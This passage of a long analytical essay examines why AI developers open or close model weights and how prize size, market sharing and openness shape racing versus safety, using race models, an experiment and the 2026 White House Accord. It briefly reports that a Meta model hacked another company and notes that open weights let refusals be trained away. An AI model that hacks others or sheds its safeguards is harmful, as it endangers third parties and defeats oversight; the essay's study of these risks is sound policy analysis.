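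Google made a similar choice with Android, its operating system for phones. It announced Android in 2007, when almost all its revenue came from advertising, and let phone makers use and modify the source code for free. Google had no profit from phone software to give up, and it feared that whoever controlled the software on phones could shut out its search engine.

Once Android was established, Google tightened its control through the parts it had kept proprietary. The app store, Maps and many background services were not open source, and phone makers needed a licence to include them. The European Commission found in 2018 that Google had required manufacturers to install its search app and browser to get the app store, and had stopped them from selling phones with unapproved versions of Android. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, which a court later cut to about €4.1 billion. In 2025,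 Google made Android's day-to-day development private, though it still publishes the code of finished versions.

Meta has less power to do this. A phone without Google's app store is hard to sell, but a company running Llama needs nothing further from Meta and can replace Llama with Qwen or DeepSeek. Meta could stop giving its best models away, but it could not make existing users accept new conditions.

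### China's developers

DeepSeek was a little-known company funded by a hedge fund when it published its V3 model in December 2024. That summer, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly. He thought that the company's lasting strength was its staff and that openness helped attract them.

Two limits also reduced what DeepSeek could have earned from a closed model. It had too few chips to serve everyone, and in February 2025 it stopped selling new credit to programmers for a time because its servers were full. Many foreign companies were unwilling to send their data to China, though some would run the same model on their own machines. Because DeepSeek could not have served these customers itself, it lost little by letting others do so.

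Alibaba has published Qwen models since 2023, which helps its cloud business. But it kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025 and the larger Qwen3-Max closed that September, while continuing to publish smaller models. Baidu moved the other way. Its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead, but Baidu published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, after DeepSeek had made a strong alternative free. The comparison predicts both changes.

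Moonshot's and Z.ai's plans are less clear. Lambert noted in mid-October 2026 that Moonshot had not followed up Kimi K3, from July, and Z.ai had not followed up GLM-5.3, from August. A gap of two or three months is too short to show that they intend to close their next models.

A government rule could determine whether Chinese developers open their models. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final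 list takes effect.

The draft would not affect existing downloads, but it would make releasing a new open model slower and less certain than selling access to it. If a model is attractive for six months, a two-month wait for a licence uses up a third of that time. A Chinese developer might then keep a model closed even if it would otherwise have gained from opening it. The draft cannot explain the closed Qwen models, which came out at least a year before it.

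### The July 2026 letter and the debate in Washington

For several years, American officials have considered restricting open models. In 2024, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence of danger to justify limits and recommended monitoring instead. By 2026, the debate was mainly about Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for help against large-scale distillation or Chinese open-weight models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

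On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and groups published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter urging Washington not to crack down on open models. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. Constantin (2026) writes in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these three would gain most from a crackdown and that the letter used their own safety argument against them.

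Zuckerberg made that kind of argument in his essay two weeks later. He argued that widely used open software has proved more secure because more people find and fix its faults, and that concentrating advanced AI in a few hands would itself be dangerous. He also opposed restrictions on foreign open models and preferred to remove the rules on training data that he said held American models back.

Most signatories had an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM sell complements, and Mistral publishes its own models. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, and that stake would lose value if free models took OpenAI's customers. Microsoft must therefore have expected to gain more elsewhere or had other reasons to sign. Google publishes the small open Gemma models and has a large cloud business, but it also sells one of the leading closed models. Google did not sign, which suggests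 that its closed-model business mattered more, although a company may decline to sign a letter for many reasons.

According to Mozilla, the government did not ban open models, but it has restricted some official use of Chinese ones. TechCentral.ie reported in October that federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek. In a November report, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). American developers still have to compete with Chinese models because private companies remain free to use them.

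### Do leaders close their models because they are dangerous?

Fear of misuse is another reason to keep weights secret, since anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals. The most capable models are likely to be both the most dangerous and the most profitable, so either motive would lead the leading developers to keep them closed.

If an equally capable model is already free, publishing another adds little danger and gives up little profit. Habibi's finding that developers with large leads publish less often therefore fits either a safety motive or a profit motive. So do the releases of gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open, which came out when comparable or better models were already available.

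We can distinguish safety from profit as a motive only in cases where the two would lead to different decisions. The delays to GPT-2 and the first Claude are examples, because a company that wanted only money would have sold the model. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit Arc Institute published Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, but left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. They had no sales to protect, so safety can affect a release when profit is not involved.

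Other cases support the profit explanation. In October 2025, Anthropic judged that its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model needed less strict safeguards than its larger models, but it still kept the weights closed and charged customers to use the model. OpenAI had published gpt-oss two months earlier, after training it for biological and cyber attacks as a test and finding that it stayed below the company's danger threshold. If danger had been Anthropic's only concern, it could have tested Haiku in the same way and considered a release.

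Neither motive explains why most developers keep obsolete models secret. Claude 2, from 2023, is much weaker than models that anyone can now download, so publishing it would lose Anthropic almost no sales. Elon Musk's xAI has published two of its older Grok models, but other developers may worry that old weights would expose their methods, or that authors suing over copyright could extract passages of their books from them.

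In a private 2016 email that OpenAI later released, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He was responding to a concern that openness could help someone reckless build an unsafe system, and he thought sharing research was useful for recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI had no product then, so the safety motive was probably real. That doesn't mean safety still determined its decisions once it had billions of dollars in sales.

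Meta could provide a clearer test. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg said Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model met them. His essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026), so the directors have a real risk to consider. Meta says Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release. If Meta published results showing that Muse Wonder would fail them as an open model, Wang's security explanation would be more convincing. If Muse Wonder passed and Meta still withheld the weights, profit would be the more likely reason.

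Zuckerberg has called it "quite dangerous" for developers to train advanced models and not release them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. His decision to keep Muse Wonder's weights closed is consistent with this view, because Meta lets the public use the model. But his argument gives a developer no safety reason to choose paid access over open weights, so security or profit would have to explain that decision.

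Developers could also train a version of a leading model without the most dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, and check that outsiders could not easily restore that knowledge. A company that keeps its models closed only for safety should be willing to publish that version, even though it would write code and contracts well enough to take customers from the company's paid service.

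## How the size and division of the prize affect racing and restraint

A developer that slows its capability research to make a model safer may finish second. That could ruin it in a winner-take-most market, but in a shared market with healthy margins the runner-up still does well. This gives some reason to hope that a developer in such a shared market can put safety ahead of speed without going out of business.

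Anthropic's history gives the argument some support. The company held back its first version of Claude, which let OpenAI reach the public first with ChatGPT. Yet by November 2025 Anthropic led Menlo Ventures' survey of American enterprise spending on models. Being late once did not ruin the company, but a single success is little evidence of how likely a late developer is to recover.

But a developer that is sure to survive may still want to race. Its incentive to do so depends on the prize gap, which is how much more the first developer to arrive earns than a later one.

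| Total prize | Split | First place | Second place | Prize gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | 90/10 | $900 billion | $100 billion | $800 billion |
| $1,000 billion | 40/30/30 | $400 billion | $300 billion | $100 billion |
| $10,000 billion | 40/30/30 | $4,000 billion | $3,000 billion | $1,000 billion |

Sharing a prize of the same size more evenly cuts the gap from $800 billion to $100 billion. If the shared market then grows tenfold, the gap rises to $1,000 billion. Coming first is then worth more than in the original winner-take-most market, even though nobody in the bottom row faces ruin.

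Suppose $10 billion of extra computing would raise a developer's chance of coming first by two percentage points. That increase is worth 2% of the gap, which is $16 billion in the top row, $2 billion in the middle and $20 billion in the bottom. The developer would buy the computing in the top and bottom rows but not in the middle one, so growth cancels the effect of sharing on this decision.

The calculation is different if racing could destroy the prize. Suppose the developers are equally matched and racing carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing. One developer can halve that risk by slowing down, but this lowers its chance of coming first by 15 percentage points.

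| Prize and split | Expected earnings if it races | Expected earnings if it slows down |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion, 90/10 | $450 billion | $361 billion |
| $1,000 billion, 40/30/30 | $300 billion | $302 billion |
| $10,000 billion, 40/30/30 | $3,000 billion | $3,024 billion |

With the even split, the developer does slightly better by slowing down, whatever the size of the prize, because a prize ten times larger also means ten times as much to lose. The size of the prize does matter if the harm has a fixed cost, such as a lawsuit or a recall, because a larger prize makes the same harm easier to accept. So the hopeful argument is more convincing for disasters that would destroy a developer's business than for those it could pay for.

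The gap may also widen after the race. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks) that compounds until rivals can no longer catch up. RAND analyzes rival blocs, but if the same happened to firms, a second-place firm that earned well at first would soon earn very little.

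### Safety when only the first to arrive wins

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of the race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

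A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors called e "enmity", meaning how much the teams dislike losing to each other. The payoffs can also represent money, in which case e is the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes as a fraction of the winner's prize.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing a little less than s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking does not pay as long as:

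s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e. With a 90/10 split, e is 800/900 = 0.89, so a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.11. If first place pays 40 and second place 30, e is 0.25 and the same leader chooses 0.4. The chance of disaster falls from 89% to 60%, which is still very high because the teams are so close. A larger prize with the same split would not change that chance.

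The 2016 paper also found that adding teams can make the race more dangerous, as can giving teams information about each other's progress. Teams that know they are nearly tied take fewer safety precautions than teams that have to guess. This counts against proposals to make developers disclose their progress, although a leader that learns it is far ahead can be careful with less risk of losing.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts this model to study what happens if developers promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In the 90/10 market, a winner that gave away half of everything above $300 billion would keep $600 billion, and the gap would shrink from $800 billion to $500 billion. The promise has to bind the winner after the race, when the winner has the most reason to break it.

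Paying runners-up more can make each developer less desperate to win, but it can also draw more developers into the race. Suppose it costs $50 billion to take part, and a weak developer has a 4% chance of coming first and a 20% chance of coming second. If the winner takes the whole $1,000 billion, the weak developer expects to earn $40 billion and stays out. With a 90/10 split, it expects $36 billion from first place and $20 billion from second, a total of $56 billion, so it enters.

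### When developers can trust each other to slow down

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, treats safety as a collective action problem. Most developers might prefer a slower, more careful industry, but each fears being careful alone. The paper lists five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, large shared gains if everyone cooperates, small losses for a firm that cooperates alone, small gains for a firm that takes advantage of others, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

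All five fit into one inequality. Let p be the probability that a developer's rival will be careful. The developer should be careful too if:

p × A + (1 − p) × C > p × B + (1 − p) × D

A developer earns A if it and its rival are both careful, B if it races against a careful rival, C if it is careful and the rival races, and D if both race.

| | A | B | C | D | The developer is careful if p is above |
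|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 50% |
| Second place pays better | 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 5 | 20% |
| First place also pays more | 10 | 11 | 4.5 | 5 | never |

The middle row supports the hopeful argument that a developer needs less trust in its rival if it would lose little by being careful alone. In the last row, the developer does better by racing no matter what its rival does, even though second place pays as well as before. A well-paid second place therefore helps only if the gain from racing against a careful rival stays small.

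Askell and colleagues admit that arriving first may not be worth much in AI. Later firms can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some scholars think latecomers often have the advantage. The low cost of following a leading AI developer fits this view. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find that a first-mover advantage leads firms to release AI too early, but that a firm may also hold back to free-ride on a rival. This kind of waiting depends on another firm going ahead, even though it may look like restraint.

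The race may also never end. Askell and colleagues describe a perpetual race, in which firms compete to stay ahead rather than to reach a particular goal. A firm that falls behind in one round then loses a few months of higher sales, much as happens now, when the best model on the market changes every few months. But firms are tempted to cut corners in every round, especially when the leaders are close together. A leader far in front has less need to trade safety for speed, so the most competitive market may not have the most careful leader.

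### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to AGI, while safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays AGI's arrival. If the same resources are spread over more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

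For example, suppose two firms have 60 units of computing each and use half for speed and half for safety. If four firms had 30 units each and used 70% for speed and the rest for safety, the industry's total computing used for speed would rise from 60 units to 84, and the total for safety would fall from 60 to 36. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the shift from safety to speed in the model.

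Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, measured by the number of firms rather than the value of their sales. A firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is smaller than this. In larger markets, the risk is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that does so, yet firms still race.

Suppose AGI would earn its owner $1,000 billion but carries a 40% risk of a catastrophe that would cost every firm the equivalent of $2,000 billion. Winning is then worth 0.6 × $1,000 billion − 0.4 × $2,000 billion = −$200 billion. A firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI faces the same risk with no chance of the profit, so its expected loss is $800 billion. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, its expected loss falls to $500 billion. Two such firms would both race, although each would be better off if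 neither did.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris (2026) that since a catastrophe affects such firms anyway, they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The university's article suggests that this helps explain why heads of AI companies warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions of dollars building it. That may be right, but a company that thought the risk was small would also spend the money, though it would have less reason to give the warnings.

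Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a similar conclusion about timing. If a rival will release a dangerous system anyway, a developer suffers the same harm from the catastrophe whether it releases its own system or waits, so making the catastrophe worse does not deter anyone. Tan proposes making each developer liable for enough of the damage that waiting becomes worthwhile again. This could work for accidents that the company and the courts survive, but a company destroyed by a catastrophe cannot pay damages.

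What governments should do about computing power also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical size. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources can lower the risk of doom because firms spend some of them on safety. Above the critical size, they can raise it. A limit on chips could therefore make an industry of many developers safer but an industry of two or three less safe.

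A larger shared market can support more developers, as the free-entry calculation implies. The growth that makes second place comfortable may therefore also push the industry past the critical size, which is a problem for the hopeful argument. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers could help in some circumstances, as could a cautious public project that competes with private firms.

However, the effect of extra firms depends on how a model represents the danger. In an earlier paper, Polborn (2025) assumed that everyone dies if the players' unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and the most reckless one determines which levels of activity can last, but additional players make the group less reckless. The two papers share an author but reach opposite conclusions, so it would be rash to base a merger policy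 on either.

### How fast three developers would race

None of these models includes an estimate of how much time a race would save. Gan (2026) tries to estimate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three similar developers go through a "takeoff period", which begins with a model that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race, and 69 months if a common rule sets the same pace for all three to maximise their joint value.

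Each developer chooses what share of its computing to spend on capability research, spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger there. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all three.

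If the developers avoid a catastrophe, each ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize Π. Arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the main version, Π is three times B, so the winner gets two thirds of the total and the others get a sixth each.

A developer accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative danger by at least:

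N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, and r is their monthly discount rate, or how much they dislike waiting for their money. κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value, Π/(Π + NB). With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25% a month. Under the common rule, it is r, or 0.25%.

The difference has two causes. First, each developer counts only a third of the danger its research adds, because the other two bear the rest, and this triples r. Second, the developers compete for the prize, which accounts for the second term. A rule that applies to all three removes that term, because nobody's odds improve if they all speed up together.

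Gan varied π but held κ fixed, which shows what happens when the developers divide the total differently. The first column below gives those values of π as shares of the total.

| Split of the total value | Computing spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 83/8/8 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
| 67/17/17 | 50% | 75% |
| 50/25/25 | 8% | 49% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
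| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Moving from a 67/17/17 split to 50/25/25 cuts the probability of catastrophe by about a third, which supports the hopeful argument. Market growth would not undo this if it increased B and Π by the same proportion, since π would stay the same. If growth went mainly to the winner, π would rise and the race would speed up.

The number of developers also strongly affects racing and risk. Two developers spend 11% of their computing on capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe. Four or five spend the maximum of 95% and face an 81% probability. These results assume that the number of developers doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each extra developer instead adds its own danger, developers may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

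### How much of the race is about the prize

If arriving early no longer improved a developer's odds of winning the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. But the share due to the contest depends on the order of the steps. If each developer first had to count all the danger from its own research while still competing for the prize, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterward would account for only 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65%.

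These percentages depend on how dangerous AI is. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the difference between racing and the common rule falls from 69 percentage points to 21. The contest then explains 69% of that difference when removed first and 44% on average. Someone who thinks AI is moderately dangerous should therefore worry less about the prize and relatively more about each developer ignoring the danger it imposes on others.

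Gan presents the numbers as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race this fast, but it isn't evidence that they will.

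No value of κ works if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. The surveys asked about AI in general, and the risk from a very fast takeoff should be higher, but the model clearly suits people who are more worried than the typical researcher.

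The common rule is also extreme, since spending 0.06% of computing on capability research is close to stopping it. It is hard to imagine companies or governments keeping that up for almost six years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the best version would spend 7.7% of computing on capability research and leave a 47% probability of catastrophe, which is much lower than 75% but still far above 6%.

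Doubling the takeoff period to 36 months leaves the general pattern intact, and the common rule then stretches the period to 84 months. The qualitative results are more believable than any of the figures. A prize that depends on arriving early makes developers race faster, and they race faster still when each ignores most of the danger. However, developers in the model fix their pace at the start, so the model cannot show a leader easing off once well ahead or a follower panicking.

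### When one developer slows down alone

Suppose one of Gan's three developers adopts the pace of the common rule and the other two respond as they like.

| Capability research by the restrained developer | Capability research by its rivals | Catastrophe if one slows down | Catastrophe if all do | Share of the benefit achieved by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
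| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One developer out of three achieves a little less than a third of what all three would achieve together. The rivals slow down, from 50% to 35% in the first row, but they keep racing each other.

Gan's formulas also give a rough estimate of how much the restrained developer loses. Its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. After allowing for the lower risk of catastrophe and for its later arrival, the developer's expected value falls by about a fifth, while that of each rival more than doubles. Restraint therefore doesn't ruin the developer, which is consistent with the hopeful argument, but the developer gives up some of its own expected value to make its competitors safer and richer. The calculation leaves out what it earns from customers along the way, so the actual loss could be larger or smaller.

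A better-paid second place can even lead rivals to speed up when one developer slows down. With three developers, Gan finds that rivals respond to one developer's slight slowdown by slowing down too if the prize Π is more than three times B, and by speeding up if it is less. In the 50/25/25 market Π equals B, so they would speed up. That market is much safer overall, but a slight slowdown by one developer would be less effective there.

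Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that if a company convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. But it is hard to make the commitment convincing, because a company can announce a slower pace and then quietly resume its research. In Gan's model it would have a strong incentive to do so, since at the pace of the common rule, another month of delay is worth 0.25% to a developer that would demand 8.25% to accept it.

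### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how 338 people, playing in pairs, behaved in a simple race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

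Every Unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Someone who always chose Unsafe reached the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked risk would play less safely. Neither prediction came true, and players often chose Unsafe even in the 90% group.

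The clearest other pattern was that players copied each other. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, which gave the paper its title. The statistical support is thin, though. Being ahead made a player significantly less likely to choose Unsafe only when the analysis controlled for the player's first move, and then only barely (p = 0.048). The effect also applied to rounds that followed two Safe choices, but being ahead did not make players more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

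The experiment does not directly test the hopeful argument, because the rewards for winning and losing were the same in every group. The risk was also private, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI developer could harm them all. Still, the copying suggests that one visibly reckless developer could make the others less careful, and that a developer that starts safely may reduce the overall risk by more than its own share. A version that varied the second prize would be cheap to run and more informative about market structure.

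### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, together with the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

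*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

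The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan therefore concludes that it will not slow the race, because a developer gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this. In Gan's model, only two things bring developers down to the coordinated pace: a common rule on research, and every developer immediately publishing every finding.

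The audits could still make AI safer if they led developers to put more effort into safety. If every developer raised its safety research from 5% of computing to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but developers would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all their remaining computing. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel about a quarter to a third of the benefit. On these figures the accord would be worth having, even though developers would respond to the extra safety by racing faster.

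Gan may undervalue how the accord could help developers agree to slow down. They can't do so unless they can check on each other, and outside auditors who already know a company's systems could later verify how it uses its computing power. Askell and colleagues also count trust among the things that make cooperation more likely. But the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results, so for now it gives rivals little reason to trust each other.

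Another limitation is that no Chinese developer signed, although several are only months behind the leaders. A limit on the pace of American companies alone would resemble the case of one developer slowing down by itself, with China's developers as the unrestrained rivals. But China's developers of open models depend partly on what the American leaders publish and sell, so they might slow down more than Gan's rivals do, though nobody knows by how much.

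### Would a joint slowdown protect the leaders?

If leading developers agreed to slow down together, they might also be protecting themselves from competition. By limiting research, they would limit how quickly their products improve, much as a cartel limits output. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the companies could spend less and still keep those customers.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much a developer could gain from a slowdown. In its four months as the company's flagship, the model earned back about $2 billion of an estimated $5 billion in research costs. If a slowdown had kept it as the flagship for ten months, with the same rate of profit and the same research costs, it would have earned back the full $5 billion. A developer might therefore support a slowdown even if it had no concern for safety.

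Whether newcomers would suffer depends on what the rule limits. Gan's common rule sets the same research share for every developer, so a developer that is behind stays behind. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would let followers catch up. If the leaders paused for a year and a follower four months behind kept its old pace, it would draw level after four months, and the leaders would lose the advantage they charge for. The follower might slow down as it ran out of models to learn from, but its position would improve. Leaders who wanted protection from competition would choose the common rule, so the version they lobby for is useful evidence about their motives.

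Expensive requirements can also protect leaders, even without a limit on the pace of research. Suppose that licences and audits cost every developer $2 billion. This is a small expense for a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, but it could keep out a newcomer that hopes to build a competitive model for less than $2 billion. Because entry costs more, the market supports fewer firms.

One reply to this objection comes from Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who told UChicago Harris that companies may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. He did not claim that their motives are purely public-spirited. On this view, a rule can serve the leaders' interests and also make AI safer, so showing that they benefit doesn't show that the rule is bad. But in the model he developed with colleagues, having fewer competitors can also be good for safety.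 Much of the objection therefore stands, and the model leaves out what customers would lose through higher prices.

Competition law makes a private agreement risky in any case. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, American courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that even this may raise antitrust concerns, although the commitments cover safety controls, not speed.

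An agreement on speed would be harder to defend as a safety standard, because research is one of the main ways AI developers compete. Gan would distinguish an agreement on the pace of research from one on prices or output, but accepts that the model does not prove an antitrust exemption harmless. The model contains no prices or demand, so it cannot show whether customers would be better off. A slower pace would free computing power to serve them, but they would have worse models for longer.

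A limit set by a government would be safer for the companies, because they would be obeying a law and would not need to make a deal with their competitors. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's work and the government caps that risk, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The government could exempt developers below a set level of capability so that newcomers could catch up. But every developer that caught up would become another competitor under the cap, and each would still gain by secretly getting ahead of the rest.

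## What opening models does to the race and to the market

When a developer publishes a strong model, its rivals can catch up for less money, and nobody can charge as much for an equivalent model. The release therefore changes the conditions in which other developers make their own decisions.

### How openness narrows the leader's margin

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more of their work. By sharing, he mainly meant promptly publishing source code and research findings.

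The argument for openness is that the gains from a method spread quickly once a developer publishes it, because more people can then use it at almost no extra cost. One developer is also less likely to monopolise advanced AI if its rivals have the same methods.

Developers with the same methods differ mainly in computing power and data, so openness will put more of them close to the front. Suppose a leader finishes a powerful system and needs six more months to make it safe. With a year's lead, it can do the work and still be first, but if openness has cut that lead to two months, a less careful rival will overtake it four months before the work is done. The leader has the same problem if safety makes its AI perform worse, as in Bostrom's example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

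A larger group of developers is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three developers and 65% with ten.

Openness could also make AI safer, because outsiders can look for dangers that the developer has missed. Bostrom thinks outsiders may help more with safety than with performance, since a developer gets clear feedback on how well its AI performs but can easily fool itself about how safe it is. He reaches no firm verdict on openness in general. He sees the loss of the leader's margin as a central concern, and recommends partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to safety work and examine a developer's plans.

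A developer could also start open and close later. Early findings would probably spread before the final stage, so publishing them does little harm. But Bostrom points out that a developer free to close at any time has not credibly promised to share the benefits of advanced AI, and making that promise was one of the main reasons to be open. In 2017 he described openness as part of OpenAI's brand, but the company has kept its flagship models closed since GPT-3 in 2020.

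The argument assumes that secrecy gives the leader a margin and that the leader would use it for safety, as Anthropic did when it held back the first Claude. In spring 2026, the best closed models were within a few points of each other on Epoch's index. If the leader had published its weights then, it would have lost only a small lead over its closest rivals. The larger effect would have been to let developers who were several months behind become rivals too.

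### If every developer published every finding

Gan finds that complete openness would slow the race. In his model, if every developer published its capability findings at once, they would all work from the same knowledge, and so would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule that maximised their joint value.

Two effects produce this result. First, a developer that does more research brings every developer's arrival forward equally, so its own chance of winning the prize stays at one in three.

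The second effect of sharing is that each developer gives danger more weight relative to speed. A developer working in secret gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only a third of the danger its research adds. When all three developers share their findings, its research speeds up everyone, but by only a third as much. Its benefit from speed then falls to a third, matching its share of the danger, so it balances the two as it would under a rule common to all three.

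The first effect lowers a developer's threshold for accepting another month of delay from 8.25% to 0.75%, and the second lowers it to the common rule's 0.25%.

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this: developers publish late, they keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. In the model, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A developer that publishes four months late can build a four-month lead, which raises its chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33% to 40%. Private research has a similar effect, because a developer can use it to get ahead. Gan's model leaves out foreign developers, who could add secret work of their own to the published findings.

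Publishing weights also reveals less than Gan's result requires. A rival can run the model and learn from its answers, but the weights don't show how to train a better one.

The model also assumes that the prize and the value of each developer's business stay the same after everyone publishes. In practice, customers could choose among several equally good AI models, and competition would reduce both. Developers would have less reason to race but also less money for research, including safety research.

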